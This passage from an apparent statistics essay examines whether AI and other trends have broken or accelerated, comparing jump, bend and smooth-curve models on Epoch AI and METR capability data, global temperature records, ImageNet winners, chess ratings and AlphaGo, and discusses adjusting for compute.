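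A jump may explain part of the speed-up. The study links faster progress to reasoning models, but these arrived in September 2024, five months after the estimated break. Lines that meet at the break can't include a jump, so a jump in September could move the estimated break earlier and make the later line steeper. The study's capability estimates show a large step, from 1.81 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June to 2.16 for OpenAI's o1-mini in September. From o1-mini to GPT-5 in August 2025, capability rose by a little over 0.5 units a year, about 1.5 times the old rate, so there may have been both a jump in September 2024 and a smaller change in slope.

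### Half a century of global temperatures

Climate scientists face the same problem with far more data. Global temperature has risen fairly steadily since the 1970s, and record heat in 2023 and 2024 prompted claims that warming had sped up. Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues tested four temperature records that run to 2023 (*A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, 2024, the journal version of *Is a Recent Surge in Global Warming Detectable?*). They found that the trend changed around 1970, or in the early 1960s if the trend lines before and after the change don't have to meet, and they detected no later change.

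Beaulieu and colleagues' detailed example uses the 54 annual values of HadCRUT from 1970 to 2023. When the fitted trend lines have to meet at the break, the strongest candidate is 2012, where warming speeds up from 0.019 to 0.029 °C a year, an increase of 53%. That change has a standard error of 0.0065, which puts it 1.5 standard errors from zero. To count as a break, it would have to reach 2.0 if the date had been fixed in advance, or 3.1 if the date was found by searching. The 3.1 comes from 100,000 simulated series without a break.

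With a scatter of 0.097 °C and 54 annual values, 43 of them before the break, the bend formula reproduces their standard error of 0.0065. A change in the warming rate is hard to detect because annual warming is only about a fifth of the scatter, whereas ImageNet's error fell by several times its scatter every year or two. Even if the break date were known and fell in the middle of the record, warming would have to speed up by about half for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

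Beaulieu and colleagues also calculated the smallest surge that HadCRUT could reveal, allowing for a search over dates.

| Start of the surge | Smallest detectable increase with data to 2024 | With data to 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 67% | 55% |
| 2008 | 75% | 39% |
| 2010 | 84% | 39% |
| 2015 | 133% | – |

For a surge starting in 2012, with data to 2023, the estimated increase in the warming rate must reach 107% to be statistically significant. The lowest such threshold for 2024, across all the temperature records and starting dates, is 55%. Because these thresholds apply to the estimated increase, a test would miss a real surge of the same size about half the time. To detect the 2012 surge with 80% power, the real increase would have to be about 137%.

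The study also shows how correlated errors can produce false breaks. When Beaulieu and colleagues fitted unjoined lines to HadCRUT and assumed independent errors, they found an acceleration in the 1970s, a new segment from 2000 and another acceleration in 2012. The residuals were strongly correlated, which invalidated the fit. The researchers also reject the one-sided test, which looks only for faster warming and is easier to pass. A few years earlier the debate was about a supposed pause, and choosing the direction after seeing the data overstates the evidence.

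Critics said the study's method or data might be too weak to detect a real surge. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on the rate of increase of global warming*, Kevin Collins of the Open University noted that ten years might be too short to show a surge, as the study acknowledges. Richard Allan of the University of Reading objected that satellite and ocean measurements, which fluctuate less from year to year, already show the Earth heating up faster. His objection is a good reason to use other evidence, but it doesn't reveal a flaw in the test. The study's finding of "not detectable yet" applies only to surface temperatures, where even a fairly large surge would go undetected.

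### Removing the noise

Reducing σ lowers every detectable size in proportion. To reduce it, Foster and Rahmstorf, in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly* (2026), removed three natural causes of fluctuation before testing: El Niño (a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific), volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun. They fitted a smooth curve to each of five temperature records and regressed what remained on measurements of the three causes, with a delay of some months. They then subtracted the estimated effects, refitted the curve and repeated these steps until the results settled. An equivalent for AI would remove the effects of computing power and research effort.

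A search that fitted joined lines to five adjusted temperature records found a break in 2013 or 2014 in every record, with over 99% confidence. Warming since then has run at 0.34 to 0.42 °C a decade, up from just under 0.2 before. Without the adjustment, no record reached 95% confidence, even with 2024 included. The result also depends on the recent hot years, since only two of the five adjusted records still reached 95% when Foster and Rahmstorf left out 2023 and 2024.

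Foster and Rahmstorf also fitted a quadratic, which has no break date, and it showed acceleration with over 98% confidence. But the quadratic puts the current rate at only 0.25 to 0.29 °C a decade. They point out that the two models can't both be right, and they prefer the broken line for estimating the current rate because it agrees better with trends over moving ten-year windows. Even with 55 years of data, the evidence that the rate changed is much stronger than the evidence about whether it changed abruptly or gradually.

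The main criticism is that the tests treat the adjusted temperatures as exact. Lenssen (2026) raises this in *How robust is our accelerometer?* but considers the methods generally sound. Robert Lund, one of Beaulieu's co-authors, makes the same objection in Live Science's *'The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014'* and sees no statistical evidence of a sudden speed-up. Foster and Rahmstorf themselves say that some of El Niño's effect on 2023 and 2024 may remain after the adjustment.

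This uncertainty could matter because the adjustment changes the estimated bend as well as the scatter. In HadCRUT, the slope change grows from 0.010 °C a year in Beaulieu and colleagues' fit to about 0.016 in the adjusted data, though an extra year of data accounts for part of the difference. By the bend formula, the scatter would have to shrink by about a fifth for a change of 0.016 to pass a threshold of 3.1 standard errors, and by half for a change of 0.010. An error in the adjustment that made the bend too large would also make it look more significant.

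Triacca and Pasini (2026), in *Recent Structural Breaks in Global Temperature Series*, find correlations between errors in the adjusted monthly data, including a leftover seasonal pattern, that Foster and Rahmstorf's noise model doesn't capture. This problem applies less to Foster and Rahmstorf's own search, which used annual averages to judge significance and monthly data only to date the break. With a more flexible noise model, Triacca and Pasini again find breaks in 2013 and 2014, all significant at the 1% level. In the unadjusted data, they get p-values from 0.037 to 0.29, and only the break in NOAA's record is significant at the 5% level.

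Tandon (2026) collected further reactions in *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, reveals study*. Foster called the 2024 result a close call, but the HadCRUT statistic was only half the threshold. Zeke Hausfather called removing El Niño "more of an art than a science" and doubted that the underlying rate was as high as 0.35 °C a decade, since another assessment had estimated 0.27. Michael Mann saw no evidence of acceleration over the past ten years and attributed the recent heat to El Niño. Beaulieu found the agreement between the five records reassuring. That agreement makes measurement error an unlikely explanation, but all five records describe the same planet, so an unusual run of warm years would appear in all of them.

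Climate models offer a partial check that doesn't depend on the adjustment. Lenssen compared simulated warming in 2000–2012 with 2013–2025 and found that the average rate rose from 0.18 to 0.30 °C a decade. But the simulations varied enough that the ranges for the two periods overlapped, so an analysis of the one observed temperature record could easily miss a real acceleration of that size.

Beaulieu cautioned that the acceleration may prove temporary and that it will take several more years of measurements to tell. By 2040, an increase of about 40% since 2012 would be statistically significant, whereas 107% was needed in 2023. Waiting won't help with the ImageNet record, because its organisers stopped adding to it five years after AlexNet.

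## Choosing between broken lines and curves by how well they predict

A broken line and a quadratic both fit Foster and Rahmstorf's adjusted temperatures significantly better than a straight line does. Rejecting a straight line therefore shows that the trend changed, but not how it changed. To find that out, the analyst has to compare broken lines and curves directly, allowing for the fact that a shape with more free parameters can follow noise more closely.

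### Penalties for extra parameters

One way to make that allowance is to add a penalty for every free value. For least-squares fits with independent normal errors, the three usual scores are

AIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + 2k

AICc = AIC + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

BIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + k·ln n

n is the number of results, RSS is the sum of squared residuals, and k is the number of free values, including the scatter σ. Lower scores are better. AIC, the Akaike information criterion, estimates how well the fitted shape would predict new results from the same process. It is biased toward complicated shapes when n is small, and AICc corrects for that. BIC, the Bayesian information criterion, approximates how probable the data are under each shape.

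A straight line has a height, a slope and σ, so k is 3. A break date adds one to k if the analyst searched for it, and nothing if the analyst fixed it beforehand. With ten results the penalties are:

| Shape | k | AIC | AICc | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3 | 6 | 10 | 6.9 |
| Quadratic; jump or bend at a fixed date | 4 | 8 | 16 | 9.2 |
| Jump or bend at a searched date; jump and bend at a fixed date; logistic curve | 5 | 10 | 25 | 11.5 |
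| Jump and bend at a searched date; bent cable | 6 | 12 | 40 | 13.8 |

To beat the straight line, a jump at a fixed date has to reduce the RSS by 18% under AIC, 21% under BIC and 45% under AICc. If the true trend is a straight line, AIC still selects the jump about 25% of the time, BIC about 22% and AICc just under 5%. A jump and bend at a searched date has to reduce the RSS by 95% under AICc, but only by about half under AIC or BIC. The AIC and BIC thresholds may still be too lenient, because both criteria count the searched date as only one ordinary parameter.

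BIC penalizes extra parameters more than AIC only when there are at least eight results, so with the seven ImageNet winners it is the more lenient of the two, despite its reputation for strictness. In raw error, AIC clearly favors a jump in 2012, at 9.5 against 16.8 for a straight line. AICc reverses the order, with 29.5 for the jump and 24.8 for the line. The straight line has the lowest AICc on all three scales of measurement, because with seven results an extra parameter has to remove 86% of the line's RSS to lower AICc.

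AIC scores for models of raw error and log error aren't directly comparable, because the residuals have different units. Subtracting 2·Σ ln|f′(y)| from each score, where f is the transform, corrects for this. AIC is then about 8 for a bend in log error, 9.5 for a jump in raw error and 10 for a straight line in log error. These differences are so small that they provide hardly any evidence for one model over the others.

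Epoch AI used AIC and BIC to compare a straight line with two joined lines on 17 successive records from its Capabilities Index, dated December 2021 to late 2025. The best break date was April 2024, as in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, on which the index builds. The joined lines scored 5.2 points better on AIC. An AIC difference of Δ corresponds to an evidence ratio of exp(Δ/2), which here is 13.5 to 1. The small-sample correction, which Epoch AI did not apply, lowers that ratio to about 2.2 to 1.

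Epoch AI left smooth growth for later work, but its published scores are enough to fit other shapes to the same 17 records. The last three columns give the difference from the straight line, so the most negative figure is best.

| Shape | k | RSS | AIC | AICc | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3 | 237 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Quadratic | 4 | 180 | −2.7 | −1.2 | −1.9 |
| Jump in September 2024 | 4 | 161 | −4.6 | −3.1 | −3.8 |
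| Bend in April 2024, date searched | 5 | 138 | −5.2 | −1.6 | −3.5 |
| Jump and bend in September 2024 | 5 | 133 | −5.8 | −2.2 | −4.2 |

The first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so that date comes from outside the scores. A single jump of 7 points that month, with progress continuing at 8.8 points a year, does about as well as a near-doubling of the slope in April, and slightly better by AICc. If the analyst had found September by searching, the date would count as a fitted parameter, and the jump's AICc would be a point worse than the straight line's. The records up to late 2025 are therefore fair evidence of a change, but they aren't enough to tell whether it was a jump or a bend.

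### Predicting results that the fit has not seen

Cross-validation replaces the penalty with a direct test. The analyst hides some results, fits each shape to the rest and measures how badly it predicts the hidden ones. In the expanding-window version, the analyst fits each shape to the earliest results, predicts later ones, then adds the next result to the fit and repeats until the record runs out.

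The analyst's choice of which results to hide determines what the test measures. Hiding results from the middle of a record tests interpolation, but two curves that agree there can still diverge sharply a year after the last result. Predicting later results from an expanding window of earlier ones tests forecasting, but it makes limited use of a short record. Neighbouring windows also share most of their data, so ten windows provide much less evidence than ten independent trials.

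Predicting well is also a different goal from finding the true shape. As a rule, an extra term improves forecasts only if its true size exceeds its standard error. A straight line therefore predicts better when a bend is real but small, because estimating the bend adds more error than it removes. If the straight line predicts better, leaving out any bend improved the forecasts, but the trend may still have one.

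Bayesian comparison starts from a probability for each shape and from a prior, a range of plausible values for its parameters. It averages the probability of the data over that range:

p(data | shape) = ∫ p(data | θ, shape)·p(θ | shape) dθ

where θ stands for all the parameters. The ratio of two such averages is the *Bayes factor*, which multiplies the prior odds. Epoch AI's BIC scores imply a factor of about 5.7 in favour of the bend. Someone who gave a bend even odds beforehand should then give it 85%, and someone who gave it one chance in ten should give it 39%.

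The averaging automatically penalises vague priors. If an analyst allows jumps of up to 40 points in either direction instead of 20, and the data fit only jumps of around 8, the average roughly halves. That factor of two would hardly matter with hundreds of results, but it can decide the outcome with seven or seventeen, so a Bayesian analysis of a short record should report its conclusions under several priors.

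### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

Epoch AI's April 2026 study uses expanding windows to ask whether AI progress has sped up. It covers four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index, starting with GPT-3.5 in March 2022;
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon;
- a mathematics index built from question-by-question results on several tests, including FrontierMath;
- an index built from WeirdML, on which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools.

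The study fits eight curves to each measure. In the table, t is the number of years since the measure's first result, and the last column leaves out σ.

| Curve | Formula | Free values |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + b·t | 2 |
| Reasoning split | one line for reasoning models, another for the rest | 4 |
| Piecewise line | one line, or two joined at a searched date, whichever has the lower BIC | 2 or 4 |
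| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) | 3 |
| Quadratic | a + b·t + c·t² | 3 |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | 4 |
| Exponential | a + b·exp(c·t) | 3 |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | 3 |

The hyperbola becomes infinite at t₀. Time horizons are already on a log scale, so an exponential curve fitted to them means that the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Epoch AI restricts the five smooth curves so that they can't represent a slowdown. The comparison is therefore mostly between steady progress and various kinds of acceleration.

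Epoch AI prepares the data in four ways to check that the answer doesn't depend on how the frontier is defined. The first keeps only models that set a record on release, and the second keeps the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third uses the current record as each day's value. The fourth draws a straight line from each record to the next and takes daily values from it, so that more frequent releases don't look like faster progress.

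The first window for each measure ends between January 2024 and January 2025, late enough to give every curve at least four or five results. Epoch AI computes the root mean square prediction error for the next result and for all results within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It chose six months as the main horizon in advance because that is long enough to be a real forecast but short enough to test on a short record. It also checks whether each ranking holds when it drops single results or, in the daily versions, a tenth of the days at a time. A curve counts as one of the best if it has a lower error than the overall best curve in at least 5% of these trials.

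The reasoning split predicted best on three of the four measures. On these, reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models, so the best description has both a jump and a change of slope. But several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on each measure, and Epoch AI concludes that it can't pin down a growth rate. The conclusions hold for all four ways of preparing the data.

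On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained their models for such restricted conditions, while the other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reward correct ones during training. However, WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, and a slope estimated over one year is so uncertain that a straight line could predict best even if progress had sped up. The result is a reason not to generalise from the other three measures, but only weak evidence that progress on this kind of task didn't speed up.

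### Sorting models by type

Splitting models into reasoning and non-reasoning builds in a break, just as splitting the ImageNet winners by method does, and its count of four free values doesn't reflect this. People drew the distinction because the first reasoning models did so well. Reasoning models also set every record on the Capabilities Index from September 2024 to the end of 2025, so sorting the record-setters by type is the same as breaking the line in September 2024 with no penalty for choosing the date.

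Prediction partly answers this objection, because a bad way of sorting models would produce two lines that forecast poorly, however striking they looked. But the early windows can't test the second line, which needs at least two reasoning models. For the Capabilities Index, the first window ends in June 2024, and fewer than four separate six-month periods fit between then and the study's publication. The split's success comes from a few forecasts, all made after reasoning models had arrived and shown their strength, so no window shows that the method would have predicted the break.

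The split also doesn't identify the cause. Epoch AI notes that developers began to use more computing power when running models, and more reinforcement learning when training them, within the same few months. The label "reasoning model" could stand for either change. A fairer comparison would be with a split by another property known at release, chosen without looking at the scores, but none of the eight curves provides one.

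### Four futures from one set of time horizons

In January 2026, METR revised the tasks behind its time horizons (METR, 2026). It combined the new estimates with those for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 from its original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The doubling time over the whole period stayed at about seven months (196 days), but the straight line fitted slightly less well.

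Jonas Moss reanalysed the revised data in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026). METR first estimates a horizon for each AI model and then fits a line through the horizons. Moss estimates the difficulty of every task and the growth of ability together in a single Bayesian model, with four possible shapes for that growth. The table shows when AI models reach a 50% success rate on very long tasks under each shape.

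| Growth of ability | Month-long tasks, mean date | 125-year tasks, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (constant doubling time) | September 2028 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

Moss scored the shapes by leave-one-out prediction, adding up the log probability that each fit gives to results held out from it. The four scores differ by at most about six points, and the predicted success rates are almost equally accurate. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. The estimate of that date barely moved from the prior, so the data contain practically no information about it.

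A METR researcher replied that the group had results going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that most of the other shapes would probably fit the earlier trend badly. The researcher guessed that a line or a slightly accelerating power law would do best over the whole range. Moss then refitted all four shapes to the combined data, and the gap between their scores narrowed to about three points, so the older data don't separate these smooth curves from one another. The older results did show a visible kink that a single smooth trend fits poorly. Moss did not fit a broken line because each run takes a long time, so it is still unknown whether one would score better than all four curves.

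Moss treats the human working times as exact, and warns that this makes the intervals too narrow. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in those times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. Such an error does not change the slope if it shifts every horizon by the same factor.

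A more serious worry is that log time may not be an even scale of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard METR's 228 tasks are for AI systems. Difficulty rises steadily with log time over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Steady progress in ability would therefore make horizons rise sharply as models crossed this flat stretch. METR's published estimates seem to avoid most of the problem. Because METR's method assumes a linear relation between log time and difficulty across all tasks, its horizons are almost identical, after rescaling, to Nguyen and Fithian's estimates of ability. The flat stretch therefore probably didn't cause the kink in METR's chart, although the same can't be assumed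 for longer tasks.

The newest results matter most for detecting acceleration, but they are also the most sensitive to method. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated horizons more for recent models than for older ones. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Fitting other reasonable curves to success against task length would lower them by up to 35%.

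### What the 2026 results add

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, with the best public models at up to 27 hours. That doubling time falls between those of Moss's two fits. The linear fit gives 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1, and the quadratic, judging from the crossing dates, implies a little over three months by late 2026.

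Some evidence suggests that the faster rate has been steady. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January data, put growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Tenfold a year means doubling every 3.6 months, which matches METR's November estimate. A bend or jump around 2024 followed by constant growth would produce that match, while a strongly accelerating curve would have produced a shorter doubling time by November. This counts against strong acceleration, but gentle acceleration would be hard to tell from a constant rate over ten months.

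Forecasts made before the results are known are a cleaner test. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) records a January prediction that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a middle range of 15 to 40 hours. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of just under five hours in November 2025. From there, the long-run doubling time of seven months gives 16 hours a year later, and the more recent one of 4.3 months gives 34. Both figures are calculated with no acceleration after 2025. METR reported 27 hours, which is proportionally closer to 34 than to 16, so the recent trend predicted better than the long-run one.

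These comparisons are rough because METR changed how it measures time horizons. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. On the old tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached 12 hours in February, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Combining that figure with the new 27-hour estimate would give a doubling time of as much as eight months, which would look like a slowdown even though METR's own trend shows rapid growth over that period. Choosing between the curves requires results on the same tasks, estimated in the same way.

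Changes in which companies are at the frontier can also affect the comparison. In a November 2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist splits the Capabilities Index by company and finds that progress roughly doubled in speed once at OpenAI, in 2024, and once at Anthropic, in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports a similar figure for Anthropic from METR. OpenAI led the industry after its speed-up, and Anthropic caught up after its own, so the industry's record could look like one continuing acceleration even though each company's record has a single bend. If an analyst fitted a curve to the industry's record and checked it against Anthropic's models, the result would reflect the change at the frontier as well as how well the curve predicts.

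### Forecasting the ImageNet winners

Later competitions allow the same kind of test for 2012. Suppose an analyst fits each shape to the winners of 2010 to 2013 and forecasts 2014, then adds the 2014 winner and forecasts 2015, and so on up to 2017. The table gives the root mean square error of the four forecasts.

| Shape | Fitted to raw error, miss in points | Fitted to log error, miss in points | Fitted to log error, miss in log error |
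|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 5.0 | 1.4 | 0.25 |
| Jump in 2012 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 0.31 |
| Bend in 2012 | 3.8 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| Quadratic | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.36 |

Every shape fitted to log error predicted later winners' error rates better than any shape fitted to raw error, and all four raw-error fits predicted a negative error rate for 2016. AlexNet looks most like a jump on the raw scale, which gave poor forecasts.

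The forecast results are less helpful for choosing the shape itself. In raw error the jump forecast best, but in log error it did worse than a line with no break. The bend in log error beat the straight line when misses were measured in percentage points and tied with it when they were measured in proportion to the error. The quadratic in log error was among the best on the first measure and the worst on the second. Its large proportional misses came in 2016 and 2017, when the error rate was about 3% or less, so they were small in percentage points. An analyst who chose the transform and the scoring after seeing these results could pick any of three shapes as the winner.

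A straight line through log error doesn't quite test whether the pre-2012 trend continued either, because its first fit already includes AlexNet and the 2013 winner. Extending the log trend of 2010 and 2011 alone gives an error of 15.2% for 2017, nearly seven times the actual 2.25%. The old rate therefore did not last, as far as it can be estimated from only two winners.

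## Adjusting for computing power and research effort

ImageNet's winners beat the trend of 2010 and 2011, but the resources used to win were changing too. Training compute had begun to grow much faster around 2010, and three times as many teams entered the classification contest in 2013 as in 2012. Whether progress broke in 2012 is therefore three questions. Did results depart from their earlier trend over time, whatever the cause? Would they have done so if everyone had kept using the same amount of compute? And did each unit of research effort start to produce more progress than before? If compute growth sped up and nothing else changed, the answers are yes, no and probably yes.

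### Compute and effort in the trend equation

To put all three questions into one equation, add two terms to the one for jumps and bends:

y(t) = a + b·t + c·log C(t) + h·log R(t) + d·1[t ≥ τ] + g·max(0, t − τ) + e(t)

C(t) is the compute used for the record system of year t, and R(t) is the total research effort on the problem up to that year. Logarithms are base 10, so c is the gain from ten times as much compute and h is the gain from ten times as much effort. Without the c and h terms, the jump d and the bend g describe the record over time. Adding the c term makes them describe what would have happened at constant compute, and adding the h term does the same for effort. With both terms included, the slope b covers only steady improvement from other sources, mainly better algorithms.

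In the following imaginary record, a higher score is better. Improvements in algorithms add 1 point a year, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 5 points.

| Year | Compute (year 0 = 1) | Score | Points due to compute | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 63 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| 6 | 250 | 18 | 12 | 6 |

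The score rises by 2 points a year up to year 3 and by 4 points a year afterwards, a perfect bend. After subtracting the contribution of compute, it rises by 1 point a year throughout. The bend is real, and extending the old line would have produced forecasts that were too low, but all of it comes from faster growth in compute.

### A chess list that changed its machines

The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) plays chess programs against one another and publishes their Elo ratings. The top rating rose fairly smoothly between 1985 and 2007, by about 50 points a year (Grace 2013, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*). Then it jumped at the end of 2008. By then, a new program, Deep Rybka 3, had taken the lead from Rybka 2.3.1, and the association had moved some programs from a 1.2 GHz Athlon computer to a four-core 2.4 GHz machine.

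The top ratings alone are not enough to tell which change mattered, but the association also ran the new program on the old machine. The ratings below come from ChessBase's *Rybka Fritz lead on the computer rating lists*.

| Program | Old machine | New machine | Gain from the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rybka 2.3.1 | 2925 | – | – |
| Deep Rybka 3 | 3066 | 3227 | 161 |
| Fritz 11 | 2919 | 3085 | 166 |
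| Deep Shredder 11 | 2913 | 3043 | 130 |
| Junior 10.1 | 2857 | 2981 | 124 |

The leader's rating rose by 302 points, 141 from the new program and 161 from the new machine, so a little under half of the jump remains after adjusting for hardware. (Fritz and Junior ran in their multiprocessor editions on the new machine, so a little of their gain may come from software.) The split is uncertain because Deep Rybka 3 played only 190 games on the old machine, and its rating there has a margin of about 50 points either way. Any error in that rating would shift points between the two shares without changing the total.

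Other evidence supports this. Grace notes that two other rating lists, which had not changed their hardware, also jumped when the new Rybka arrived. The Swedish list's jump was larger than theirs by roughly 120 points, which is how much the average program on the Swedish list gained at the time.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* measures the step as a four-year discontinuity and attributes it partly to hardware and partly to software. The trend of 50 points a year also includes hardware progress, so halving the four years would not give the software part. If half of the trend came from faster machines, software was adding 25 points a year, and the adjusted jump of 141 points equals 5.6 years of software progress. The unadjusted jump of 302 points equals 6.0 years of the unadjusted trend. Adjusting the jump requires adjusting the trend too, and the jump's size in years may then hardly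 change.

This case is clean because somebody ran a combination of method and compute that is missing from the ImageNet contest. No entry in that contest shows what a hand-designed system could do with AlexNet's compute, or what AlexNet could do without it.

### AlphaGo's hardware

AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. Many people saw the win as a sudden leap, and the argument since has been about how much of it was due to hardware. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* describes the equipment as "powerful but fairly standard hardware", with 48 ordinary processors and eight graphics processors, but those figures are for the single-machine version. A distributed version used about 1,200 processors and 176 graphics processors, and DeepMind tested even larger configurations.

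Match results give a rough estimate of how much the extra machines helped. The distributed version won 77% of its games against the single-machine version, a lead of about 210 Elo points. It used 22 to 25 times the hardware, so each doubling added about 45 points. The single-machine version won 499 of 500 games against other programs, a lead of nearly 1,100 points, though one loss is very little to base that figure on. At 45 points per doubling, no plausible difference in hardware would close that gap.

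Extra hardware probably helped more at the low end, though. Across all the configurations DeepMind reported, hardware alone raised AlphaGo from about 2200 points, amateur strength, to well over 3000. If the rival programs ran on machines near the bottom of that range, hardware could explain a good part of AlphaGo's lead. There is no test of a rival program on AlphaGo's machines, and the rivals' designs might not have been able to use them.

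The older trend is also in dispute. Other teams had started adding deep networks to their Go programs, and one program from Facebook had climbed two to three amateur ranks within a few months. AlphaGo's step is smaller when measured against that recent trend. It still looks like a jump, since a lead of several hundred points would remain under fairly generous assumptions about hardware. But this conclusion is much less certain than the one about chess.

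### When compute is part of how a method works

The main objection to adjusting for compute is that it can remove the effect the analyst is looking for. Large networks and graphics processors arrived together. Computer History Museum's *AI and Play, Part 2* lists graphics processors and large datasets such as ImageNet among the things deep learning depended on. If deep networks won because they could use a week of training on two graphics processors to become more accurate, then compute is a *mediator*, a step on the path from the new method to the result. Holding it constant would remove the part of the method's effect that came through compute.

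An earlier example comes from Go, where a search method called UCT appeared in 2006. Programs could then once again make effective use of more processors, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. Adjusting later results for processors would credit the hardware with gains it could not have produced before UCT.

The next example has a new method and ten times the compute arriving in the same year. The numbers are scores.

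| | Old compute | Ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 50 | 51 |
| New method | 53 | 57 |

The record jumps by 7 points, from 50 to 57. The new method adds 3 points at the old level of compute and 6 at the new level, so the size of the jump "at constant compute" depends on the level chosen. The adjusted equation assumes that c is the same for both methods. If c differs, the equation needs another term, k·1[t ≥ τ]·log C(t), which lets the return to compute change at the break.

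*Shapley values*, from game theory, are a common way to split such a total. The analyst adds the two factors in each possible order and averages what each one contributes. Here the method adds 3 points if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, so its share is 4.5, and compute gets 2.5. The split treats both factors alike and adds up to the total, but it is still a convention.

Defenders of adjustment reply that the adjusted and unadjusted results are useful for different questions, and this seems right. A forecaster who wants next year's error rate needs the unadjusted record, while someone who expects compute to stop growing, or who wants to know whether the ideas of 2012 were unusually good, needs the adjusted one. On any view, adjustment should remove the compute growth that came from cheaper chips, because chips were getting cheaper anyway and this would have helped whichever method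 was in use. But a system's compute figure does not separate that growth from the compute people bought because the new method could use it.

Growth in compute may also influence which algorithms researchers develop. Recent algorithms tend to work best at large scale, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have built them that way because they were scaling up compute. It adds that under a long-term limit on compute, researchers might find algorithms that make better use of small training runs. In that case, subtracting the effect of compute from the real record would not show what the record would have been had compute stayed constant.

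### Why a short record cannot separate compute from time

In the imaginary record above, the bend vanished because the value of c was known to be 5. Suppose an analyst has to estimate it from the seven scores. Compute itself follows two joined lines with a bend in year 3, so the following descriptions all fit perfectly:

| Gain per tenfold compute (c) | Other progress per year (b) | Bend (g) |
|---|---|---|
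| 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 |

If log compute is an exact combination of the other explanatory variables, no test can distinguish its effect from theirs. This problem is called *collinearity*. Real compute figures scatter around their trend, so the collinearity is usually only partial. If the other variables explain a share R² of the variation in log compute, the variance of the estimated coefficient c on log compute is 1/(1 − R²) times what it would be if compute were unrelated to them. The standard error is 3.2 times as large when R² is 0.9 and ten times as large when R² is 0.99.

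ImageNet's record is close to the worst case. The full equation has six coefficients, so seven winners leave only one degree of freedom. The bend in training compute also falls around 2009 or 2010, just before the suspected break, so the bend term and the compute term could each account for the same change.

Systems with unusual amounts of compute for their year help with this adjustment. *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a discussion of estimates for image recognition, makes this point and explains why such systems are scarce. Techniques for large models often do worse than older techniques when scaled down, so few people have a reason to refine small models.

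Even those systems can mislead, because laboratories do not choose their compute at random. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, works this out for the amount of training data, and the argument carries over to compute. A laboratory tries an algorithm on a small scale, sees how good it is, and then decides how much data to use. Let ε be the part of the algorithm's quality that the analyst cannot see, D the amount of data, and V the variance of ln D around its time trend. In a large sample, the estimated return to data is then

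β·[1 + Cov(ln D, ε)/V]

where β is the true return. If better algorithms get more data, the covariance is positive, the data take credit that belongs to the algorithms, and algorithmic progress looks too slow. If a laboratory with better algorithms scales up less because it is already ahead, the bias has the opposite sign. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year came out as 16.5% with a correlation of 0.5 between data and hidden quality, and as 93% with a correlation of −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much hidden quality varies, which nobody knows.

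Under the formula, this bias also grows with collinearity. For a given correlation, halving the spread of ln D around its trend doubles the bias. A team that believed in deep networks in 2012 had good reason to buy graphics processors for them, so an adjusted estimate would probably attribute too much of AlexNet's gain to compute.

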